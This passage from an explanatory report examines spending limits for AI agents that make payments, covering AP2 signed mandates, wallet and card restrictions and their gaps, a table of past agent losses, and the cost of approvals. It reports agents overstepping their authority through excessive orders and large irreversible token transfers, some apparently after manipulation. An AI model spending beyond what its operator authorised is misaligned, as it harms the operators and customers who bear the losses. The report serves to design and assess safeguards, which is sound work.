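AI Village's approval tool for outreach protected strangers' time rather than money. On its first day, a bug lost the agents' requests, and their emails went unsent rather than going out unapproved, which is the better way for a safety measure to fail. It is hard to credit the tool with preventing any complaints, because the agents were already under a general ban on unsolicited contact. The tool also slowed the agents down, and AI Digest's summary of the fundraiser, which a model wrote, lists slow approvals among the obstacles.

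### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software enforces limits outside the model, regardless of what the model outputs. According to the documentation for AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, companies are building new tools for this because existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. A merchant therefore can't tell what authority an agent has.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* solves this with mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. If the user is present, they see the finished order and sign a mandate for it. If not, they sign an open mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy. The agent later fills in a specific purchase and signs it with its own key. The company that supplies the payment details checks both signatures and compares the purchase with the limits before releasing those details. AP2 requires ordinary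 code for this check, even if the company uses a language model elsewhere, and treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. UCP, a checkout standard that works with AP2, requires purchases attempted without mandates to fail.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of approved sellers, a maximum frequency and a range of dates. In one example, a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 at a single shop within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute. In the newsroom, they would have immediately shown who approved the PlayStation.

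Wallet providers offer similar limits. In Dakota's system, an agent's mandate takes effect only after an authorised person or key other than the agent's own has approved it. A wallet can also delay large transfers to give the operator time to cancel them. Card companies can issue cards that work only once or only for certain payments. Sacra's *Smart Virtual Cards Enable Autonomous Spending* describes cards that a company restricts to a particular seller or a maximum amount before an employee uses them. An agent could use the same kind of card.

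These tools also have weaknesses. The agent drafts the mandate that the user signs, so a manipulated agent could propose loose limits and a hurried user could accept them. A total budget also requires someone to keep a running total across purchases, which is harder than checking one payment. Farigate, a small company whose software checks AP2 mandates, records the total budget as evidence but does not yet enforce it, so an agent could stay within the limit for each payment and still exceed the total.

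Spending limits are also easy to set incorrectly. Dakota's documentation warns that if each recipient has its own limit, every new recipient adds to the total an agent can spend. An agent that may pay each of ten suppliers $200 a week can spend $2,000 a week, and adding an eleventh raises this to $2,200. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a recipient. AP2's page on payment mandates defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

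### Would these limits have stopped the losses?

| Loss | Most relevant limit | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's tungsten cubes | Cap on the order | Partly; the selling price was still too low |
| Discounts, refunds and free snacks | None on payments to suppliers | No |
| The newsroom's PlayStation | Cap per order | Only if the approver had refused |
| Mona's ten orders in 48 hours | Maximum frequency | Yes |
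| Snacks an employee bought with Luna's card | Card tied to approved sellers | Probably |
| The onion contract, had it gone ahead | None on payments | No |
| Freysa's prize | Cap on each transfer | Yes, but it would have spoiled the game |
| AIXBT's 55.5 ether | Cap or delay | Probably |
| Lobstar Wilde's tokens | Cap on each transfer | Yes, if the wallet valued the tokens |
| Tokens from Grok's wallet | Second approval | Yes, if someone had been responsible for the wallet |
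| Money lost after the theft of Ayrey's X account | None on the bot | No |

The limits would have helped agents that held cryptocurrency the most, because these agents lost money in single large transfers that usually couldn't be reversed. A $500 cap would have allowed the gift of about $300 that Lobstar Wilde meant to make, but blocked its actual transfer of tokens worth $442,000 on paper. To enforce that cap, though, the software would have needed the tokens' dollar value. AP2 expresses its limits in official currency codes such as USD, and a new memecoin doesn't have one, so the operator would need a separate limit on the number of tokens.

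Whether spending limits would have protected AIXBT depends on where its operator kept them. Limits offer little protection if an intruder can change them in the same control panel that gives the agent its instructions. Requiring a separate key to change them would have been safer. A delay might have been less useful, because the break-in reportedly happened at 2 a.m. UTC. If the team was asleep, a one-hour delay could have ended before anyone looked.

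Grok's wallet would have been harder to protect. Requiring a second approval would have stopped the transfer, but there may have been nobody to give that approval. AP2 does not cover this situation either, because its current version excludes cases where one shopping agent passes authority to another.

A payment limit could have stopped the shop from paying $260 in January under the onion contract, but the shop would still have owed the money, so the limit might even have been misleading. To prevent the debt, the operator would have had to control what the agents could promise, for instance by having a person sign every contract and telling customers that no other agreement was valid.

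There is little direct evidence of how such limits perform under attack. No one claimed the prize in the APort Vault contest, which is encouraging, but the organisers designed both the authorisation check and the contest. The other judgements in the table are based on what happened in each case, not on a test with the limit in place.

### What tighter limits cost

Anthropic's required checks led to higher prices and longer waits, which may have put off some of Claudius's customers. Anthropic expects that one of the industry's hardest tasks will be designing guardrails that cover an agent's varied behaviour without destroying the agent's economic value.

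If a person paid $25 an hour spends five minutes approving an order, the approval costs the business about $2. That is small compared with a $500 purchase, but it is a fifth of the profit on a special order that makes $10, and the customer has to wait until the approver is free.

At Andon Market, an employee's lack of authority to take payment prevented an easy sale. Stan reports that John Torous and Jill Noorily, two researchers from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs there in June 2026 while Luna was offline. With a card reader, the employee in the shop could have sold them the mugs in a minute, but nobody had given the employee permission to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The researchers then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs finally arrived broken.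 The restriction was probably an oversight rather than a deliberate safeguard, and it protected nothing.

A low cap can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Mona had to pay a $13,000 deposit before the café could open, which no agent with an $80 limit could have done alone. If Andon Labs had raised the general cap to $13,000, Mona could have spent that much on any other purchase, such as canned tomatoes. An operator can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each recipient, such as one payment of $13,000 to a named company and $200 a week to the grocery wholesaler. But someone has to set these limits and update them whenever the agent finds a better supplier, which may be often because these agents are good at finding suppliers.

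Payment limits do little to stop small, foolish orders. Almost any reasonable cap would have allowed Willison's example of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and probably Luna's order of 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. According to Stan, Luna put the 999 it didn't need on sale in the shop. A ban on selling below cost would be a drawback here, because it would stop Luna from clearing them at a loss.
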